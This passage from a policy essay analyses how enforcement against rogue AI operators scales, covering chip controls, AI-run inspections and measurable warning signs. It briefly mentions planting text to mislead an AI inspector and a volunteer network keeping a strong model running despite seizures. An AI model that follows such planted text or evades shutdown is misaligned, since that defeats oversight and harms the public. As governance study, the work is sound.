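If there were ten times as many rogue builders, the defenders in Drexler's proposal would not necessarily have ten times the work, because a fix for a software flaw stops a thousand attackers as well as one. Adaptation has the same advantage in prevention, but police would have roughly ten times as many crimes to investigate.

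Bostrom's panopticon would cover everybody, so its cost would depend on the size of the population and stay about the same however many builders there were. A narrower version, covering only people who ran strong models, would be cheaper at first, but its cost would grow with every new builder.

Controls on chips take the least work to enforce at first, but that work grows the fastest. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, regulators who began with a limit of 758 chips would have to lower it to 253 after one year and about nine after four. Even if nobody made another chip, the maximum number of clusters above the limit would rise from 22,500 to 1.8 million over those four years. By then, inspectors would be visiting small businesses and some homes.

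### Enforcement by AI services

AI services could do much of the monitoring. The IAEA already uses AI to help review surveillance footage and other data, and reports that this makes better use of its resources.

If a four-hour check by a person cost $300, checking 101,000 flagged operators would cost about $30 million. An AI service that did each check for $5 would cut this to about $500,000. But at that price, a government could examine all 100 million operators for $500 million, and would be tempted to because the first test misses people who know how to avoid it. With the error rates assumed above, examining everyone would flag 950 rogue operators and a million harmless ones.

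Making monitoring cheaper does not make it less intrusive, and may lead to more of it. High costs have limited how many people the police can watch closely, and AI would remove much of that limit. The European court regarded automatic collection and filtering as a milder interference than examination by an analyst, but the judges were considering search terms, not software that can read someone's messages and judge what they intend to do. If an officer acts on that judgement, it makes little difference to the suspect that no human read the messages first.

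AI can make inspections less intrusive when both sides agree on a narrow question for it to answer. Under the structured transparency that Drexler and Bostrom favour, an AI inspector could examine a laboratory's records, report only whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit, and delete what it had read. That would protect trade secrets, and the laboratory could help design the system. An inspector on a home computer would need access to nearly everything the owner does on it, and the owner would have to trust the inspector to report only whether a limit had been exceeded.

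AI checks may also make the same mistakes as each other. If the second test were run by a copy of the model that ran the first, it would tend to be wrong about the same people, so the number of false alarms could be closer to 30,000 than to 1,000. Enforcers would need different models, different evidence and some human investigators. A rogue operator could also plant text on a computer to mislead the AI inspector.

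### What keeps enforcement at the upper tiers

Enforcers can leave private persons alone for as long as the agents they most need to stop depend on organisations they can supervise. Several conditions have to hold, and each can fail in a way that someone could measure:

| Condition | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|
| The most dangerous agents need large models | A model that fits on one consumer graphics card finishes The Last Ones in most attempts |
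| Strong models run in known data centres | Inspectors can't find a growing share of the chips that manufacturers have sold |
| Hosting companies know their customers | Providers have records on a shrinking share of the attackers whom police identify |
| States accept inspection | A country with a frontier developer refuses inspectors or expels them |
| Someone can shut down any large agent system | A volunteer network keeps a strong model running after the authorities have seized some of its machines |

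The condition about large models may fail first for hacking, possibly during 2027 if models that run on home computers catch up as quickly in hacking as they have in general ability. Even then, someone with one computer could run only a few strong agents at a time.

Missing chips would be easy to interpret if manufacturers had to report their sales. If they sold ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors could find only 9.2 million, the missing 800,000 would be enough for more than 1,000 clusters at the American limit. Some would be broken or in storage, but a gap that widened every year would suggest that inspectors were losing track of large operators.

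Banks or other filers had already reported the main suspect in nearly nine out of ten of the American tax authority's new cases. AI investigators could measure how well hosting companies know their customers in a similar way, by publishing the share of cases in which a model provider, hosting company or chip rental firm already had records on the attacker. If that share fell from 90 to 50 percent within two years, attackers would be moving to their own hardware or hiding behind false identities. Investigators would have to report unsolved cases separately, because attackers who leave no records are the hardest to identify.

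Bollinger and colleagues argue for building an international monitoring body now, one that is independent of AI developers and has arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data. Such a body could also collect these measurements while most strong agents still run on other companies' computers.

If one of these conditions failed, governments might still avoid searching homes. Someone with a private agent still needs a bank account to launder stolen money and a DNA supplier to make most pathogens, and those businesses are few enough to supervise. Searching people who are not suspected of anything would become a serious option only if one person could carry out a catastrophic attack with a home computer and ordinary goods.
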